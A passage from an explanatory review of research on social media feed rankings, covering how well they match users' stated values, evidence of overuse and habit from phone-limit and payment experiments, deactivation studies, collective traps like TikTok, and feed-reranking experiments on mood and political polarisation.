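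The study has several limitations. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. The researchers compared the feeds at a single moment, so they can't say whether the feelings last. The chronological baseline is itself partly shaped by the ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. The ranked feed could also include tweets by strangers, which the chronological feed left out, so those tweets may explain part of the difference.

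A later audit avoids this last problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, looking only at posts from accounts the users followed. They asked users about their own values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, and had a language model label the values in each post. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in those posts, which suggests they had chosen the accounts sensibly. The correlation with the values in the posts X's ranking promoted from this set was −0.15.

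The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. These are weak correlations, and a post that expresses someone's values isn't necessarily one they want to read. Still, the ranking poorly matched what people said about themselves in both audits, which used different questions and samples and took place more than a year apart.

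### A feed made from the answers

Milli and colleagues also tried selecting tweets by people's own ratings. They scored the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. This selection contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness.

The improvement was smaller than it seemed. The selection people had asked for was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between this selection and Twitter's.

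The small pool of tweets may partly explain that result. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. A company with millions of posts could offer more. Many tweets also tied for a place in the top ten. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the selection became much less hostile and did not favour the reader's side any more than before. But this tie-break replaced the user's judgment with the researchers', which defenders of revealed preference warn against.

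### Quick clicks and slow ones

People often choose what to click on a feed without much thought, which makes revealed preference harder to defend, and these unconsidered choices may have the most influence on the ranking. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from one person to the next. That makes them easier to predict, so software built to predict behaviour will favour them. The paper offers a framework and has no new data. The problem also arises outside feeds. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that imitates a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses when the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgment.

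Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested the idea with an experiment on prejudice, which psychologists have often found to be stronger in snap decisions. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly attached names to them that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. To vary the time pressure, they gave some participants five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, and others fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

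Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer seemed to belong to their own group, a difference that could easily be chance. Rushed participants chose films recommended by other reviewers about 18% of the time, and films recommended by own-group reviewers 3.1 percentage points more often. The researchers then trained one recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

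A second experiment, with 753 white men, was less convincing. Their choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the slight favouritism measured was a little smaller among the men who were rushed. Yet the recommender trained on the rushed choices again favoured the men's own group more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the other recommender. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many choices, so it can reveal a bias too faint to detect in any one set of clicks. That may be right, but a recommender can also turn a chance pattern in its training data into a ranking that looks reliable.

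Agan (2025) has since registered a larger version of the experiment, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, and plans to include 1,600 white men. According to the registration, it can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points between the rushed and unrushed groups. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so the larger version could miss an effect of that size.

Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook itself. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated friends' posts among the first 60 items in their feed, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for "definitely want to see". Among posts that people rated equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no favouritism in either country in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of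 suggested friends. In a separate survey, users had said they think harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to.

A gap of about one place in sixty is small, and the two lists differ in much more than how carefully people use them. The researchers also asked how much people wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. A comparison from a smaller group of 104 users is more telling. Friends of their own race had written 45% of the ten posts they rated highest and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The ten posts at the top of their feed fell in between, at 51%.

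Some kinds of engagement match users' values better than others, so it matters which ones a company counts. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, whichever party they supported. Replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. One explanation is that people reply to argue. Replies made up only 7% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's published formula weighted them far more heavily than likes, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues stress that nobody has yet tested this mechanism directly, and their engagement data came from 149 people. People who reply to argue may also be doing exactly what they want, for example when they dispute a claim they think is dangerous.

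### Flattering answers

Like behaviour, surveys may mislead us about what people want. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, their answers often fail to predict what they do, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A white user may rate a Black friend's post generously if an interviewer is watching his screen. Many people who say they want fewer angry tweets may just wish they were the kind of person who does.

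Agan and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that participants hid a preference for their own group. They did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. To hide such a preference, participants would have had to keep a running count over dozens of posts. The researchers also argue that a wish to look good should have distorted answers about suggested friends as much as answers about posts. This argument is weaker, because people have little reason to try to look good when they say how familiar someone is.

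The Twitter study offers better evidence because its answers weren't especially flattering to participants. People trying to look fair-minded probably wouldn't have rejected so many tweets from their opponents, or kept attacks on those opponents while objecting to attacks on their own side. They could still have exaggerated their dislike of anger in general, but participants in both studies seem to have been fairly candid about what they liked.

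The evidence that prejudice comes from haste is mixed. On Facebook, people's considered ratings showed almost no preference for friends of their own race or religion, so a feed based on those ratings would mix the groups more than one based on clicks. But on Twitter, a feed based on people's ratings separated the parties more. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, a feed based on what people say they want will sometimes give them a narrower view of the world than one based on their clicks.

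Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in the ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back. If those answers reflected only good intentions, a feed that relied on them would fill up with worthy posts that nobody wanted to read, and people would leave. The support is modest, since companies may well be more willing to share their successes than their failures, but it suggests that people's answers contain something true about them that their clicks miss.

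People can answer truthfully but hastily. Someone answering several questions about each of twenty tweets in a row has little time to reflect, so some researchers have begun designing systems that try to infer reflective preferences in other ways.

Asking users about one item at a time also fails to detect overuse in the model. A person may want each of fifteen videos and still wish she had stopped after five. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend and comparing the answer with how long they do spend. In their model the difference is p/(1 − p) items, so a user who wants five and watches fourteen has a p of 0.9. They add that a company shouldn't aim only to reduce the difference to zero, since people who never open the app don't overuse it either.

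## Do people use platforms more than they would choose?

Ratings of single posts can't detect overuse, so researchers also have to ask about total time. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put average use at more than two hours a day for over 5 billion social media users.

It isn't clear whether that average is still rising. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the research paper behind the brief, cites the same compiler's 2020 figures of 3.8 billion users and about two and a half hours a day for the average person with internet access. The number of users has since grown by about a third, with no clear increase in the time each one spends. But the two averages may not cover the same people, and "more than two hours" is too imprecise to show a small change.

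Many people say they would like to use their phones less. Of the 1,933 Americans in the economists' study, 42% thought they used their phones the right amount and 0.5% too little. The rest said they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by about a third. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) cites another survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their devices and 60% wanted to change their habits.

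Apps' polls of their own users are weaker evidence. The screen-time tracker Moment asked its users which apps they were happy or unhappy to have spent time on. People who install one probably already worry about their screen time, so their answers can't represent everyone's.

Even a representative survey records only stated preferences, so economists look for choices that cost people something.

### How economists measure a self-control problem

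People have a self-control problem with a platform when they use it more than they would have chosen in advance or approve of afterwards. Researchers can't identify this from a log of screen time, so they have to give people a chance to choose in advance and compare that choice with their actual use.

One way to test whether people use platforms more than they would choose is to offer them limits on their own future use, which economists call commitment devices. Someone who always does what she planned has no reason to want a limit, since she can close the app, and a limit might get in her way if her plans changed. Someone who sets one anyway, especially if she gives up money to keep it, probably expects to use the app more than she would approve of.

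Another way to test this is to pay people to cut down for a few weeks and keep measuring their use after the payments stop. If they go straight back to their old use, they were only responding to the money. If their use stays lower, past use was partly driving later use, which economists call habit formation. The payments also show how much people value the minutes they give up.

Researchers can also ask people to predict their own use. People who fully understand how weak their self-control is will predict correctly, even if they dislike how much they use a platform, while those who don't will guess too low.

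Allcott and colleagues model these ideas in terms of money. When people plan ahead, they value time on an app at what it is worth to them compared with doing something else. In the moment, they act as if each hour were worth an extra amount, which the economists call temptation. Suppose an hour on Instagram is worth 50 cents less to someone than an hour spent another way, and temptation is $1 an hour. The night before, she would choose to skip it. When the time comes, it seems worth 50 cents more than the alternative, so she opens the app. Temptation resembles moreishness in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, but it is measured in dollars, so an experiment can estimate it.

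### An experiment on two thousand phones

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults under 65 through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app built for the study that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. They spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists count all six as social media, although people also use browsers for many other things.

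A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of what the control group used, so a large share of their time on these apps was worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

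Separately, a random 60% of participants got a feature that let them set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then extend the limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all.

Nobody paid the participants to set limits, and at the start only 23% said they were moderately or very interested in doing so. But 89% set a limit low enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had kept to them, but they often extended them.

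Participants also chose between keeping the feature for three more weeks and taking various sums of money. On average they gave up $4.20 to keep it. About 42% would give up nothing, and 20% would give up more than $10.

People in the control group only slightly underestimated their use over the next three weeks, by about six minutes a day, or 4%, although the survey had just reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for accuracy. The economists estimate that people fail to anticipate about a quarter of the temptation they will face, and most of those who overuse these apps seem to know that they do.

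They also seem to understand habits without acting on what they know. The people offered the payments learned about them three weeks before they began. Cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier, and they correctly predicted that a cut would last. But before the payments began, they reduced their use by only 12% of the amount the model predicts for someone who takes habit fully into account.

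The limits reduced time on the six apps by 22 minutes, but about 12 of those minutes went to other phone apps, on which people had been less likely to set limits. The economists detected no such shift with the payments, and they can't explain the difference.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is much more than the 22 minutes the limits removed, and the difference comes from the model.

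A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or about 22 minutes per dollar. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, which at that rate is as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have. The economists use that charge as their estimate of temptation, assuming the limits removed all of it.

Habit then enlarges the effect. According to the model, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next and 0.10 in the one after. If all the later additions are included, each minute carries over about 0.49 minutes. Those minutes feed the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is:

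immediate effect / (1 − carry-over) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

The experiment therefore measured 16%, about half of the 31% result, and the rest is a projection that depends on the model being right. Allcott and colleagues point out a problem with the projection. If habit works as the model assumes, the limits should have removed more time as the weeks passed and old habits faded. Instead, their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes by the last week. Participants may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments.

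The true figure could also be higher than 31%. Participants who could extend their limits didn't escape temptation entirely. Most of the economists' alternative calculations gave larger effects, as did adjusting the sample to look more like American adults in general. But the surveys helped participants set their limits, and the economists suspect people would use the feature less without that help. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more because of it.

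People vary widely around this average. In the model, self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for roughly a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Many people seem to want limits on their phone use, but few use the free ones on their phones. Only about 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to restrict their phone use. Allcott and colleagues suggest that existing tools may be too easy to override, that people may not know about them, or that volunteers in an experiment may want limits more than other people do. They also suggest that the wasted time may not be worth much to the people who waste it, an explanation that favours the platforms.

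The experiment doesn't show how much of the overuse comes from the way a feed ranks posts. Games and messaging were also among the apps that participants most wanted to use less, and a messaging app usually has no feed to rank. Williams, as a teenager, even overused a calculator. To show that ranking causes overuse, researchers would have to vary the ranking and see whether people then wanted tighter limits.

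### Quitting for several weeks

In a 2018 experiment, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. *Digital Addiction* reports that these people spent 60 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and that their score on an index of well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. The payments in the 2020 experiment produced the same improvement, which in that case came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression in that experiment were too small to distinguish from chance.

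*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) then reported a much larger study of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Researchers at Meta took part, but the academics had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block any results.

All participants agreed to leave their platform for at least a week. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 for staying away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 for staying away for one. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Before and after, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Some also let the researchers track their app use.

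| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time on that platform | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | no significant change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Improvement compared with the average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |

These improvements are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, they are equivalent to about four in every hundred people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because the team tested 61 outcomes, and it does not meet their significance threshold after they adjust for that number.

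The effect may be larger than average for some users. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other age and sex group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so another study should test it before anyone relies on it, even though it fits a common worry about young women and Instagram. For Facebook, the effect was larger among people over 35.

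The phone-tracking data suggest one reason why the averages are so low. People spent about three-quarters of the time they would have spent on Facebook, and all of the time they would have spent on Instagram, on other apps. Participants in the 2018 study reported spending more of the time offline, but they were relying on memory. The larger study mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, so it provides little evidence about how people would feel if they spent the time on offline activities instead.

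Seven earlier experiments, most of them with fewer than a thousand people, found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, about twice as large as the newer figures. The newer figures deserve more weight because results from small studies vary more, and researchers may be more likely to publish the striking ones.

These results still describe a particular kind of user. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and the study accepted only people willing to leave for $25 a week. Someone with family overseas might have asked for more money, and might have felt worse after leaving.

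The small effects on mood are consistent with the evidence of overuse. A person can spend most of an hour a day on videos she would rather have skipped without becoming sadder. But people feel only slightly better after five more weeks without a platform, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these platforms make the average adult miserable.

### What people would charge to leave

Even if people overuse social media, most would not be glad to lose it. Economists measure how much people value something by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up, and sometimes carry out the deal so that people have a reason to answer honestly. In large online experiments of this kind, the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without the site for a month. A later experiment put the median at about $32 for users who saw no ads, and found no significant difference for users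 who saw them.

Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans a total of from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

This supports the platforms' case better than time spent does. Someone who names a price for a month without Facebook is choosing in advance rather than while scrolling, and she chooses to keep the site. Economists use such advance choices as the standard for identifying overuse.

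A user can value a site and still overuse it, because the payment she would want for giving it up reflects all her time there, and only the last part of that time is overuse. Suppose her first half-hour each day, when she reads messages from friends, is worth $2 more to her than anything else she could do. The second half-hour is worth 50 cents more, and the third is worth 30 cents less. If she stays for all three, she gains $2.20 a day and would want at least that much to give up the site, but she would gain $2.50 if she left after an hour.

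Allcott and colleagues estimate this loss with a model in which users lose almost nothing on the first excess minute, but the loss rises until the last minute is worth $1.09 an hour less than the alternative. The average loss is therefore about 55 cents an hour. Over 24.3 excess minutes a day, this comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Participants gave up a similar amount, $4.20, to keep their limits for the same period.

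Across 254 million American users, the loss would be about $20 billion a year, which is less than the lowest estimate of what one platform is worth to its users. The calculation leaves out long-run effects, because three weeks is too short to show whether people who cut down for years would find more peace of mind or regret losing touch with friends.

### The collective trap

The sums that people demand have another weakness, unrelated to self-control. Someone who says she would want $50 to leave TikTok is imagining that everyone else stays, so part of the $50 may be compensation for being the only person who left.

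Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram by themselves, and then how the students felt about everyone on their campus leaving together. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026), three of the same economists, put the sample at more than 1,000 students. They define a product market trap as a product that many people feel pressure to use because others use it, though they would prefer it did not exist.

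The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports how much students valued TikTok over four weeks, on average. Users valued their own access at $55 while their classmates stayed, and at $39 if fewer other people on campus used it. But they would have paid $24 to switch TikTok off for the whole campus, themselves included. The average payment rose to $43 when students who didn't use TikTok were included.

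One person could reasonably give both answers, even though they look contradictory. Suppose a student's views match the averages for users, and a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her. She would pay $24 to have that instead of her present situation, so her present situation is worth −$24. Quitting by herself would leave her another $55 worse off.

| Over the four weeks | Value to the student |
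|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone has it except her | −$79 |

A TikTok user acting alone can choose only between having the app and being the one person without it. She loses less by having it, so she keeps it and demands $55 to leave. But she would pay to have it removed for everybody. She isn't making a mistake or struggling with self-control. An economist who saw only the $55 would still conclude that TikTok makes her better off.

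When the researchers asked students why they used an app they wished would disappear, the students most often cited fear of missing out. A limit on her own phone would not help a student with this fear, because she already uses the app as much as she thinks she should, given what her classmates do. Neither better metrics nor more willpower would remove this source of the gap between platforms' goals and users' own.

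The trap may be less severe on other platforms. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When product markets become collective traps* summarises an earlier version of the study with slightly different figures. In that version, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. They would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok, but only $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

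There are other reasons for caution. College students live close together and share jokes and trends, so they probably lose more by staying off a platform than a retired person would. Some may also have answered the question about the whole campus by considering what was good for other students rather than for themselves. A student who enjoys TikTok but thinks it is bad for her classmates might pay to remove it, and the averages can't separate that motive from a wish to get off the platform herself.

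Not everyone in a trap wants to get out. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a model with two kinds of user. "Instigators" join early because they gain visibility and status, and their presence puts pressure on others. "Resistors" dislike the platform but eventually join because they would lose too much socially by staying away. In such a network, people with many followers may be worse off if the platform disappears, even though the average user gains.

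Some parents have dealt with a similar problem by acting together. In the United States, more than 145,000 families have joined Wait Until 8th, a pledge to keep smartphones from children until the end of eighth grade, according to Allcott and colleagues. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

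The trap and the self-control problem can also reinforce each other. If one student scrolls an hour longer than she meant to, she posts and replies more, and her friends miss more by staying off the platform. The 31% estimate leaves this out because the model treats each person's use as independent of everyone else's.

### Regret, habit, overuse and addiction

People often say "addicted" when they mean different things. Someone who wishes she had spent the evening differently feels regret. If using an app this week makes her use it more next week, she has a habit, which may be a good one, since people also form habits by learning what a product can do for them. If she uses the app more than she would have chosen in advance, she is overusing it. Someone with a clinical addiction, which is more serious, has difficulty controlling her use and continues despite harmful consequences.

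Economists use "addiction" for habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues think this definition closely matches the clinical features of gambling disorder, the behavioural addiction listed in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric diagnostic manual. But the economic definition doesn't require serious harm. It therefore includes people few doctors would treat, such as a woman who uses Instagram for two hours a day, would have chosen an hour and three-quarters, and finds it a little easier to use less after a week off.

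The DSM-5 does not list social media addiction as a disorder, and researchers disagree about how to define it. The World Health Organization listed gaming disorder as a medical condition in 2018, so experts don't rule out addiction to something on a screen.

Participants in the 2020 experiment answered 16 questions that the economists adapted from two psychological scales. In their answers, 84% reported often or always having at least one experience typical of moderate addiction, such as using the phone for longer than intended. For severe addiction, 41% reported often or always having at least one of nine symptoms, which include losing sleep and trying and failing to cut down. On average, only 11% reported any given severe symptom that often. Most participants said their phones made their lives better, and 19% said worse.

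Calling oneself addicted is an even less reliable sign of addiction. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that many more Instagram users call themselves addicted than have symptoms that would put them at risk of addiction. Many of those who call themselves addicted but lack these symptoms may simply have a strong habit.

The experiments give good evidence of habit and overuse among adults, and surveys show that regret is common. This evidence gives much less support to the claim that most users are clinically addicted. A minority may well be, most likely among the 13% of participants who lose more than 100 minutes a day, but time alone isn't enough for a diagnosis, which depends on how the use affects the rest of a person's life.

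Allcott and colleagues collected their data in 2020, before short videos spread across social media platforms, and they think newer features could have changed how much people overuse the platforms. Their participants' average age was 34. The results were similar for those under 30, but the study included nobody under 18, and the addiction claims now in court mainly concern that age group.

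## How strongly does a feed steer one person?

Someone who spends 15 to 20 seconds on each short video sees 180 to 240 an hour, and software selects every one. Written posts go by about as fast. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tracked 1,256 Americans who used X on their computers. The participants viewed an average of 158 posts in 43.8 minutes a day, or about 216 an hour.

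The software can use each reaction to choose what to show next, but there may be a delay. X loads posts in batches of roughly 30, so at that rate a user gets about seven new rankings an hour. Lingering over a post can't affect the feed until the next batch.

These choices give a feed many chances to steer someone, but most may have no effect. To find out, researchers run experiments that change the feed and measure people's behaviour, mood and opinions.

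### What people see and how long they stay

Researchers can test the ranking as a whole by switching it off. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting users a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The three-month experiment included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

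Unlike experiments that pay people to leave a platform, this one can separate the effect of the ranking from everything else the platform offers, because both groups kept the same apps and the same friends. It doesn't show whether the extra time was worthwhile.

On both platforms, the chronological feed also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than Meta's ranked feed did. On Facebook, however, it showed them fewer uncivil posts.

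Hiding a small part of a feed can also change how long people spend on it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) gave a browser extension to 742 heavy desktop users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension hid rude or hateful text from a random group for six weeks, removing about 7% of the posts, comments and replies on their screens. This group's time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and they saw 27% fewer ads there. But they spent 1.8 minutes a day more on Reddit and other sites where the extension hid nothing.

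The researchers' survey of 4,120 other people suggests that someone may open a toxic thread out of curiosity and still wish it had never come up. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, yet people seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones. They did not ask for more to read posts that merely contained swearing. So the extension may not have taken away something its users wanted, even though revealed preference would imply that it did.

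Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 Americans to either one of five new feed rankings or the platforms' own for six months, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Two of the new rankings moved constructive posts up, and the others added news or political posts chosen to challenge stereotypes or appeal to both parties. On average, people with the new rankings spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own feed was not perfectly tuned for time spent. All three changes were under half a minute a day, but the new rankings ran through a browser extension that worked only on computers, and most social media use happens on phones.

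Rankings have a much larger effect on what people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the X feeds of people in the treatment groups for a week, after three days of ordinary use. It targeted political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, which normally made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For one treatment group, the extension moved these posts much further down, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the group's controls did. For the other, it added extra ones, and participants saw 23% more than their controls. Across all groups, including the controls, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

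### Mood

Facebook ran the best-known experiment on mood. For a week in January 2012, its data scientist Adam Kramer and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, altered the feeds of 689,003 people. They hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group, and some that contained negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly fewer negative words. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations.

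The words people post aren't a direct measure of how they feel. Someone may keep a cheerful story to herself when her friends seem gloomy. The experiment is famous mostly for the outcry over Facebook's failure to ask users first, which came when the results were published in 2014. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) studied how emotions spread on Twitter without altering anyone's feed. They objected to manipulating content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people involved.

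Piccardi and colleagues got consent from all participants and asked them directly about their feelings. Short surveys appeared in the feed near where a hostile post had been or would have been, and participants answered a longer survey after the experiment. The table compares each treatment group with its own control group.

| Measure, in points on a 100-point scale | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
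|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |

Hostile posts therefore made people angrier and sadder as they scrolled. But when the researchers later asked participants how often social media had made them feel these emotions over the past week, the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The effect on mood seems to have worn off quickly.

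In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 desktop users, using a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding them worsened people's mental health, raising an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. Symptoms did not change in a separate control group for whom the extension hid the same share of posts at random, so the harm didn't come from gaps in the feed.

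The researchers think the filter removed social contact along with the abuse, because people also learn from a friend's angry post what those around them care about. Participants with the filter felt lonelier, and the effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The explanation is plausible, but the sample is small, and the true effect could reasonably be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. In a much larger sample, Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their five rankings taken together. One of the five moved toxic posts down without hiding them.

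### Political opinions

Guess and colleagues found that three months with a chronological feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The Meta collaboration found similar results when it reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources. Two later criticisms cast doubt on the conclusion many people drew from these findings, that feeds don't polarise their users.

One limitation is that, for part of the study, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking, which the control group saw. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made a series of emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and that the published study did not account for them. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent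 observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

This mainly weakens their findings about misinformation, because the normal ranking may spread more of it than the study suggests. The changes may also have made the two feeds more alike, which would make an effect on attitudes harder to detect, but they aren't evidence that there was an effect.

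The other criticism is that Meta's participants had used ranked feeds for years, so switching the ranking off for three months might not undo any effect it had already had on their views. In 2023, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues ran an experiment on X, without the company's help, that tested switching the ranking on as well as off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* (2026) reports a sample of 4,965 active users in the United States. Over seven weeks, people who moved from a chronological feed to the ranked one shifted toward conservative positions on some issues, while those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers had suspected that first exposure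 to a ranking has a lasting effect on behaviour.

Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings, by about two degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 after a week. They compare this with three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both figures are accurate, but "three years" sounds much larger than "two degrees". The study also took place in an election summer, and its participants had unusually political feeds. During the first three days, 32% of the posts they viewed were about politics or social issues.

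Over six months, the new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 degrees. An index of partisan hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The team tested ten main outcomes chosen in advance, which weakens this evidence, because ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time even if the rankings had no effect. Still, hostility fell under all five rankings, and the overall drop was close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Participants under the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

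The experiments show that a ranking closely controls what people see and clearly influences how long they stay. The results on mood are less consistent. Piccardi and colleagues found effects on anger and sadness only while people were using the feed, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but in the 2026 toxicity study symptoms were still raised twelve weeks after the filter began. Researchers find small effects on opinion or none. A ranking acts directly on what people see, and companies tune it to keep them on the feed longer, whereas opinions also depend on family, work, other media and existing beliefs.

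### Two weeks without mobile internet

None of these experiments tested whether feeds weaken people's ability to concentrate. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 trial by Noah Castelo and colleagues, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. They asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text, and go online on a computer. One group had the block for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so the researchers could compare the groups.

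Participants did better on a computer test of sustained attention during the block. The researchers describe the gain as about as large as the decline from ten years of ageing. Mental health and life satisfaction also improved, and people spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing others in person.

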